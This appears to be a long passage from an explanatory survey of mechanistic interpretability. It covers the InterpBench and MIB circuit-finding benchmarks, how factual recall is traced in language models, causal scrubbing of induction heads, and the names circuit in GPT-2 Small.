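InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 write 26 of these programs and took the other 59 from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of the circuit for the names task. In this version, one step detects a repeated name, another passes that information on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names. The main evaluation covers this network and 16 of the others.

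The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so each new network has some heads that the program doesn't need. Gupta and colleagues match each program step to a randomly chosen head, or to the MLP, in the same layer. For the names network, they match each step to a whole layer, so its answer key is coarser. They trained the 16 main networks until, on held-out inputs, every patch to a matched component had the same effect as in the program and no patch to an unmatched component changed the answer. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

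They then patched every node with its value from another input and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 networks, patching any circuit node changed practically every output. Patching a node outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in the network that computes the fraction of "x", 4% in a network that extracts unique tokens, and 1% in all the others. Replacing the outside nodes' activations with averages also had little or no effect. In networks trained without the strictness penalty, nodes outside the circuit often had large effects.

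Zero ablation gave less clear-cut results. The table shows them for four of the networks, along with results from a harder test that simultaneously replaces all the nodes outside the circuit with their averages.

| Program | Largest effect of one outside node: value from another input | Largest effect of one outside node: zero | Accuracy with all outside nodes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" | 9% | 43% | 0% |
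| Opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Removing consecutive duplicates | 0% | 7% | 83% |
| Detecting spam keywords | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Constant contributions can explain the results in the zero-ablation column. In the bottom row of the $3x + 2$ example, setting B to zero changes the answer from 5 to 3, although B carries no information about the input. Gupta and colleagues found that, among nodes outside the circuit, most of those with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

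Constants can't explain the results in the last column, because averaging preserves them. Either small varying contributions add up, or replacing so many activations at once takes the network outside the range it was trained on. Gupta and colleagues interpret the results the second way. The "x" network scored 0% partly because they counted any answer off by 0.05 or more as wrong. But only 84% of its answers came within 0.25 of the original, which is a wide margin when the correct answers are fractions between 0 and 1. For this network, the answer key describes the effects of single patches much better than it describes a circuit that can work alone.

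The answer key also doesn't specify how a head works internally. Training constrains each head as a whole, so the network may use the head's attention pattern, the information it copies, or both. When Gupta and colleagues score a method that treats queries, keys and values separately, they count the whole head as found if the method finds any part of it.

### How natural the networks are

To test how realistic the SIIT networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks without prescribing a circuit. They compared histograms of the weights for the "x" program and found that the KL divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the compiled one.

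They also ran ACDC, the greedy search, at many thresholds on all three kinds of network, and measured accuracy after replacing everything ACDC rejected with averages. Across thresholds, accuracy in the SIIT networks had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in the ordinary ones, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks. Networks trained without the strictness penalty had a slightly higher correlation, 0.86, so enforcing the circuit may make the networks slightly less realistic. ACDC tended to find the true edges less easily in the SIIT networks than in the compiled ones.

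Networks with similar histograms can still have different mechanisms, and the ordinary networks in this comparison were tiny and trained on one algorithmic task. Gupta and colleagues also measured GPT-2 Small, where the effects of patching nodes inside and outside the circuit differed much less than in most InterpBench networks. Patching a node in the published names circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside ones. The GPT-2 figures exclude the first MLP layer, which the published circuit doesn't classify, though patching it almost always changed the answer. In most of InterpBench, the corresponding figures are close to 100% and 0%.

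### Which methods find the trained circuits

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks and scored their edges by AUROC. ACDC did best overall, and the table compares it with each of the others. The middle column is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting half, so 50% means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
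|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork Probing on nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 54% | 0.03 |

Conmy and colleagues could not separate ACDC from Subnetwork Probing on their smaller set of tasks, so separating them here is a real benefit of having more networks with known circuits. ACDC's lead nearly disappears against the edge version of Subnetwork Probing, so much of its lead over the node version probably comes from selecting edges directly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.10 on 16 networks means only that they didn't detect a difference.

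The training may have put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in the networks, possibly because training continued until every patch gave the right answer. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, a small change in an activation barely affects the output, even if replacing the activation would reverse the answer. Plain attribution patching relies on the response to such small changes. Integrated gradients also measure the slope partway to the corrupted input, where the probabilities are less extreme.

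InterpBench has since become easier to do well on. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 of their own test cases and also adapted PGExplainer, a technique for explaining graph neural networks, to learn which edges of a transformer matter. The adapted version reached a median AUROC of 0.950, about the same as their own graph network. They describe both only as competitive with the older methods.

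Some of the tasks are also poor tests of circuit finding. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the networks that were public in 2024 and concluded that some did not work as intended and others only memorised answers. They rated five programs the most robust, including the "x" and bracket programs, which did worst in the ablation table above. Many of the programs added later transform each number separately, for instance by cubing it or taking its cosine. An MLP layer can do this without information from other positions, so there is little circuit to find.

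### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench network performs one task, but a language model uses the same components for many. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to close this gap by training several known circuits into one network and making them share MLP layers. They hoped this would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs and are common in language models.

They worked with four small tasks:

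- checking whether parentheses balance
- checking whether a string has more left parentheses than right ones
- deleting consecutive duplicate letters
- deleting letters that have appeared before

Every input began with a token that identified the task, and one attention head read that token. The circuits shared MLP layers but not attention heads.

Patching between tasks sometimes left the loss undefined. If the source is a parenthesis task and the base is a string of letters, swapping the task token means the network must balance the letters "a b c", and the program defines no output for that. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced the mismatched tokens with random ones from the right vocabulary. Training only on pairs from the same task would have avoided the problem, but then no patch would have trained the correct head to read the task token.

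They also simplified the training by combining the three parts of the loss into one. The original procedure updates the weights three times per batch, once for each part. Combining the parts had previously worked worse, but it worked after they made the optimiser discount past gradients faster. InterpBench's later networks use the same approach.

They published the trained networks as *polysemantic-benchmarks* in August 2024 but never tested whether the neurons were polysemantic. The loss doesn't prevent an MLP layer from serving two circuits with a separate group of neurons for each. They had planned to use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, but recognised that if an autoencoder didn't find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the training that was supposed to create those features could be at fault.

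### Measuring circuits without an answer key

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes one InterpBench network alongside four pretrained language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. Researchers can therefore test whether the methods that best recover a known circuit also do best on language models.

For the InterpBench network, the score is AUROC against the known edges. The language models have no known edges, so the benchmark measures behaviour there. Let $m$ be the average logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

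$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything corrupted. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than this, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, which gives a curve of faithfulness against size. The benchmark summarises the curve in two ways:

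- Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the model.
- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, with no upper limit.

Suppose one method's faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its circuit grows to 10% of the network, and then stays at 1. Its distance is 0.05 and its performance ratio is 0.95. Another method's faithfulness is 1.5 for every circuit up to half the network and 1 for larger ones, because its smaller circuits leave out components that work against the right answer. Its distance is 0.25 and its ratio is 1.25. The second method scores better on the performance ratio, although its circuits describe the model less accurately.

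A method can do well on both measures by choosing its edges differently for each. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching with integrated gradients over the inputs has a ratio of 1.85 and a distance of 0.03. These numbers must come from different sets of circuits, because a set that exceeds the model by 0.85 on average has a distance of at least 0.85. Keeping the edges with the most positive scores raises performance, while keeping those with the largest absolute scores also retains the components that oppose the answer.

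### Do the rankings carry over?

AUROC measures how well a method ranks edges, with chance at about 0.5, while circuit-model distance measures a gap in behaviour and has no fixed chance level. Because the scales differ, we can only compare the order in which the two measures place the methods. The table uses figures that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reproduces from the benchmark. "Replacement" is what each method substitutes for an edge's value during its search.

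| Method | Replacement | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance on GPT-2 Small, names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | Corrupted prompt | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | Average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching | Optimised constant | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching | Corrupted prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | Corrupted prompt | 0.71 | 0.03 |
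| Random | None | 0.44 | 0.75 |

All five methods beat random scores on both networks, so the known circuit can separate a method that works from one that does nothing. It is much less useful for choosing among the five. Attribution patching with averages ranks second on the known circuit, but on GPT-2 Small its distance is about ten times that of the best methods. The choice of ablation probably explains much of this difference. The benchmark tests every circuit with values from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that used the same values in their search. Miller and colleagues traced ACDC's low scores on compiled networks to the same kind of mismatch between search and testing.

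The methods' ranking may also change partly because the measure changes, even if each method works equally well on both networks. Circuit-model distance depends only on behaviour, so a method can score well with edges that are not in the answer key, as long as the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference. Scoring the known-circuit network by circuit-model distance as well would help to separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the network.

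Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that can't recover accurate circuits there won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models. None of the five methods in the table fails on the known circuit, so we can't use their scores to test this claim directly. But a researcher who kept only the three methods with the highest AUROC would have discarded two of the three that did best on GPT-2 Small.

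Rankings don't carry over reliably between language models either. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each edge directly, had a performance ratio of 2.30, higher than every form of attribution patching. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, its ratio was only 1.21, while both versions of integrated gradients scored 1.63. Integrated gradients over activations came first on the known circuit and had the lowest distance of the five tabulated methods on the names task in Qwen-2.5. But on hard science questions in Llama-3.1, its distance was 0.37, about twice the 0.18 of plain attribution patching. So some of the failure to transfer comes from differences between tasks and models, and would remain even if the artificial network were perfectly realistic.

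### Results since the benchmark appeared

Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 shared task on finding circuits, which used the benchmark's private test prompts. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the edge scores from three forms of attribution patching with those from EdgePruning, which they start from attribution scores instead of from scratch. This hybrid had the highest performance ratio on the names task in GPT-2 Small, 2.43, just above that of exact edge patching.

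Nikankin and colleagues improved how circuits are built from edge scores. An edge can have a positive score on some samples of a task and a negative one on others, so they resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also controlled how many of the selected edges had positive scores. Their circuits had some of the lowest distances, including 0.01 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1. On simple multiple-choice questions in the same model, however, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

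Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method tied for the lowest distance on the names task in GPT-2 Small, at 0.02, but its distance on that task in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 for random scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric. It gives no score on the known-circuit network for any of the new methods, so these results can't show whether doing well on that network predicts doing well on language models.

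The benchmark's leaderboard remains open, and researchers also use its tasks in other work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adapts the integrated-gradient methods to a newer attribution rule called RelP and tests it on Llama-3.1, where the correct circuit is again unknown.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduced JuntaLearner, which patches components in sets and learns which sets matter. It starts with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and gradually shrinks them to isolate the important components. On the benchmark's public test prompts, a single run without tuning had a better circuit-model distance than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits also reduced task performance more, even after subtracting the average reduction on other tasks.

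Vaidyanathan and colleagues also criticise the benchmark's two area measures. Both give the step from 1% to 2% of the network the same weight as the step from 50% to 51%, even though almost any ranking already reproduces the behaviour at the larger size. In one comparison on subject-verb agreement, both measures gave a better score to a method that needed larger circuits and then overshot the model than to one that recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. Their alternative gives more weight to small circuits.

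## Tracing a factual completion in a real language model

The Nobel circuit needs only one head and one neuron. If language models stored facts the same way, patching a prompt about the Space Needle would identify one head that gathers the words and one neuron that supplies "Seattle". Researchers have run such searches since 2022. The first results pointed to a fairly small region of the network, but later experiments suggest that more of the network is involved and that it is less neatly organized.

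### Restoring a damaged name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a form of denoising called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its activations.
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model probably gets the city wrong.
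3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation put back, and measure how much probability "Seattle" regains.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject (the thing the fact is about), recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

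They then restored clean states while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding attention outputs fixed made no such difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recognise the subject and add facts about it to the stream, with each fact spread over several layers, and that attention later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt.

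To test it, they rewrote facts in a single MLP layer. The layer's second matrix $W$ turns a vector $k$ of neuron activations into an output $Wk$. Let $k_*$ be the activations for "Space Needle" and $v_*$ an output that makes the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the layer's activations on ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other facts. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, and a strong new output from one layer could simply outweigh what the other layers add. So a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that the layer held the original fact.

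### Changing the corruption, the window and the metric

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with two kinds of corruption, random noise and swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time on 145 pairs of prompts. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but with swapped names the peak hardly stood out. Across different window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the swap peak.

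Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives later layers inputs unlike anything in training. They found some evidence for this on the names task in GPT-2 Small, where certain heads normally put 58% of their attention on the correct name. With noise, those heads put 26% and 21% on the two names. Swapping the names instead of adding noise kept the usual pattern, with the names' roles reversed. The amount of noise also matters, since according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still produce the right answer if the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used.

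Noise may also produce a higher peak than swapping because it removes more information, including the fact that the subject is a landmark. Zhang and Nanda don't dismiss the noise results as an illusion. In another model, GPT-J, swapping produced the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

The window of layers also made the peak look sharper. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they found only a weak peak at layer 15, even with noise. Restoring 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as adding up the layers' separate effects did. The layers therefore interact, as the inputs to an AND gate do, and we can infer little about any one layer from their joint effect.

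These three ratios use probability, which can make additive contributions look like an AND gate. But the choice of metric can't explain the whole excess, because the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger across all the metrics and corruptions Zhang and Nanda tried.

Even the focus on the subject's last token depends partly on the metric. The table shows the total effect of patching MLPs at that token, divided by the total effect at the subject's middle tokens.

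| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens matter more than the last one.

### From the subject to the answer

Information about the subject still has to reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between chosen positions to find out when it gets there. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, they stopped the last position from attending to "Beats Music" for several consecutive layers and measured how much the probability of "Apple" fell.

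Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is owned by"), reduced it by 35% to 45%. The relation had its largest effect in earlier layers, so the last position seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues also examined what information the vector at the subject's last token contains by that point. They converted this vector into scores for vocabulary tokens, as if it were the model's final vector, and took the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. With the average embedding of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL, only 4.1% did. Early MLP layers were the main source of the added information.

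They describe recall in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject at its last token.
2. Attention carries the relation to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right fact from the subject's vector.

They observed the third step in about 70% of predictions, and found that these heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. So some of the knowledge is in attention heads as well as MLPs.

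This differs from the Nobel circuit, where the neuron looks up the answer itself. At "Beats Music", the model has not yet processed "is owned by", and the text so far doesn't determine which fact it will need. It therefore prepares many facts and selects one later.

The roles of attention and MLPs also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen-based models.

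### Looking for the neurons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain the lookup neuron by neuron. They narrowed the problem to one attribute, the sport an athlete plays, and studied how Pythia 2.8B looks it up for about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

The team first simplified the circuit. Early attention layers bring the parts of a name together at its last token. The next five MLP layers do the job of the Nobel circuit's single neuron, turning that combination into a vector from which a linear calculation can recover the sport. The team could isolate these five layers, feed them the sum of the name's token embeddings, and still get the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

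The MLP layers build on one another's results, and the representation of the sport improves gradually from layer to layer. When the team patched the connections between these layers to cut them, performance suffered. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, a collection of AND gates like the Nobel neuron, each reading the name tokens directly. Such neurons could work in parallel, so cutting the connections should have done little harm. The team could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer.

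They stopped there and recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table that produces an embedding for a whole name, much as the embedding matrix does for a single token. Researchers can then study what that embedding contains without explaining how the network computed it.

Nothing in the words "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, so a model has to memorise the link, and memorised facts can be difficult to interpret. A network that has learned a general rule may have meaningful intermediate steps, but one that only needs to store arbitrary pairs can mix them together in any way that gives the right output. The team also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels, with complete control over the data, and found them no easier to interpret than the language model. A small network therefore isn't necessarily easy to interpret, even when the researcher knows every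 fact it stores.

### Several contributions to one answer

The heads that deliver the answer don't need to work as AND gates either. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda argue in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) that several independent mechanisms each raise the logit of the right answer. Each may be too weak or unspecific to produce the right answer on its own, but their contributions add up.

Take "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads respond mainly to the subject and raise several facts about it, while others respond mainly to the relation and raise many countries. With invented numbers, this might look as follows:

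| Contribution | "Italy" | "Rome" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "Colosseum" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| From "country" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Either contribution alone leaves two words tied. Together they give "Italy" about 99% of the probability shared among the three words, even though no single component computes whether both conditions hold.

When researchers use a single logit difference, their choice of wrong answer determines which half of this circuit they find. Comparing "Italy" with "France" cancels out the contribution from "country", so only the subject heads seem to matter, while comparing "Italy" with "Rome" cancels out the subject's contribution instead.

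### More than one path through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested how much of the processing at the subject's tokens a model needs. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they chose 2,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

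One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". Their search works like this:

1. Take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into every later layer at the same positions. Find the earliest layer for which the answer is still "German". No further processing of the name is necessary after this layer.
2. Run the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the activations at his name.
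3. Feed Merkel's original embeddings directly into a later layer, and give the skipped layers the activations from the Gates prompt. Find the latest layer for which the answer is still "German".
4. Take that layer's output and again skip as far ahead as possible. Continue until the name needs no further processing.

Using activations from the Gates prompt in the skipped layers makes this a stricter test than leaving those layers unchanged. Attention at later words can read from those layers, which now contain only evidence for "English".

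The layers that remain form a path. Hochman and colleagues also ran the search without requiring it to finish by the layer found in the first step, so it could find a deeper alternative.

| Average per path | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
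| Size of skips, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Most facts therefore need several layers of processing, but the processing finishes early. In Qwen, 78.6% of the main paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama. In both models, about four fifths of the facts had an alternative to the main path. In about a third of cases, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer.

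The vector at the end of a path is necessary but often not enough. Replacing it and everything above it with activations from the other prompt almost always made the model fail. Keeping that vector in all the higher layers and replacing everything below it still made Llama fail on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. Information apparently also reaches later words from earlier stages of the subject's processing. However, some of these failures could occur because the replaced layers supply evidence for a wrong answer, in addition to lacking the right one.

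To check whether this misleading evidence had shaped the paths, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without it, giving each skipped layer the most recent vector from the path instead. The average number of steps hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended deeper, at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. The number of steps therefore seems more reliable than the exact location of the alternative paths.

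The search also can't rule out that a skipped layer contributed to the right word's lead, because it accepts a skip whenever that word remains the model's top answer. And because it treats each layer as a unit, it can't show which heads or neurons contribute to the answer, or whether Qwen relies more on attention.

The deeper paths provide redundancy under intervention, but Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use them in an ordinary run and that they could be leftovers from training. However, the search probably missed other paths that work, because it considered only two end points and took the longest possible skip each time.

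They suggest that these results help explain an earlier finding that the best layers to edit often differ from the layers where patching locates a fact. If a fact has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the information came from.

### From Dallas to Austin

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

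They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. Since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, they first trained a substitute with 30 million features for the model's MLP layers. Only a few of these features are active at a time. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output, removed the weakest nodes and connections, and grouped related features by hand.

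In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. Both the "Texas" features and this group activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the group for capitals largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for capitals led to answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because the swap produced a specific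 new answer instead of generally disrupting the output.

Researchers have since found the same intermediate step in open models. *MicroLens* (2026) reads words from the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B-it. "Texas" is among the top five words at the "Dallas" position from layer 6, and it reaches the last position at layer 23, three layers before "Austin" does. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at the "Dallas" position again produces "Sacramento".

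The full graphs are much messier than this summary. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling, divides the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into at least 45 clusters. Many concern other states and hardly affect the answer. Intervening on a cluster about capitals changed the answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Intervening on the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%, but "Austin" remained the most likely answer.

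### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph can show that "Dallas" activates "Texas" without showing how the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues note that other researchers have studied single steps of recall in more depth than their own graphs allow. The connection from "Dallas" to "Texas" may represent the same kind of multi-layer lookup that Google DeepMind's team could not reverse-engineer.

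The graphs also take attention patterns from the original model as given. They can show what information a head moves, but not why the head attended to that position. For the induction circuit that continues "N" with "athan", such a graph would connect the earlier "athan" to the prediction but leave out the interesting part, the matching of the two Ns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add the results to the graphs.

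The replacement also doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly. Each graph represents the difference with "error nodes", which influence later features but have no interpretation. Interventions can't fully make up for this, because they usually act on whole groups of features and may succeed even if some connections in the graph are wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The published examples come from those successes, and even these graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas graph therefore shows that two-step recall can happen inside a model, but not how often it does.

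### How the Nobel circuit compares

| Property | Nobel circuit | Recall in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Components | One head and one neuron | Several layers for the lookup, then more heads to select the answer |
| Combining conditions | A strict AND gate | Partly additive, with interactions between layers |
| Routes to the answer | One | Often several, though some may work only under intervention |
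| Choice of corrupted prompt | Changes which parts patching finds, in ways the reader can calculate | Can also change where the main effect appears to be |

Conditions combine differently in the Dallas example than in the Nobel circuit, where "Peace" without "Nobel" contributes nothing to any answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "capital" still promotes capitals after researchers suppress "Dallas", so the model answers with the wrong capital. A researcher who measured only the logit for "Austin" might mistake this for an AND gate failing completely.

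The first two operations still happen in the same order as in the Nobel circuit. Attention gathers the words of a name at its last token, and MLPs then look up what the combination means. The model has to combine the words first because many other people share the name "Michael" and many others share "Jordan".

The circuit doesn't need the later selection step because "Nobel Peace" ends exactly where the model has to predict "Prize", so the neuron can write the answer straight into the output. A toy version of "Beats Music is owned by" would need at least one more head, at "by", to fetch the company's owner from the facts stored at "Music". It would also need a way to specify which fact that head fetches.

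## Patching real attention circuits: extra parts, backups and opposing heads

Trained transformers also have previous token heads like the one in the Nobel circuit, and these feed the induction heads that continue repeated text. This pairing is one of the simplest known circuits in language models, so it is a good test of how much a two-part account leaves out.

### Testing the two-head account of induction

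Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The name consists of three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should continue with "ley". The textbook account makes three claims about the induction head at the second "urs":

- Its query, which determines what it looks for, comes only from the embedding of the current token, "urs".
- The key it matches, at the earlier "ley", comes only from a previous token head, which has recorded there that the token before was "urs".
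- The value it copies comes only from the embedding of that "ley".

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood Research tested these claims on a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. They measured the model's average loss, or prediction error, only on predictions that follow tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they ran the two induction heads on a different text. An explanation of the heads has to account for that difference of 0.053.

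They then took every input that is irrelevant under a hypothesis, replaced it with its value from the other text, and measured how much of the 0.053 remained.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Include every first-layer head, with its average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
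| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave the previous token head and three "same token" heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, treat the "same token" heads as always attending to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The textbook account recovered only 35%. The third row helps because the induction heads seem to match longer fragments, such as "D" and "urs" together. The "same token" heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Since all the copies have the same embedding, the result is nearly the same as attending to the current token alone, and the last row tests exactly that. Redwood Research preferred this version to the one that scored 91%, because it makes a more specific claim about what the heads do. (The introduction to their write-up gives 89% for the refined hypothesis, but the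 final experiment gives 86%.)

The two-head account therefore has the right main parts but leaves out many of their inputs. Someone using ordinary patching could easily miss this, because cutting the connection between the two heads damages the behaviour, as the account predicts.

Induction heads in larger models are also more varied than the textbook version. *Not induction heads created equal* (Saanum, 2025) examines five of them in Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the current token had appeared earlier in the text with different continuations, the heads generally used the words before the current token to attend to the right continuation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. If patching a head's output into a new text raises the probability of several upcoming tokens, not just the next one, the head probably carries a whole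 word. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a study of models trained on synthetic data, describes the effects of several induction heads as additive.

Induction heads still matter at this scale. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova found that even a minimal ablation of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B lowered performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%, bringing it close to random guessing.

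### The names circuit in GPT-2 Small

A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 Small ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* attributes most of this behavior to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table lists them roughly in the order they act.

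| Class | Main heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | After the first "John" | Record that the previous token was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 2 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | 2 | Second "John" | Use the previous token heads' record to signal the same thing |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
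| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

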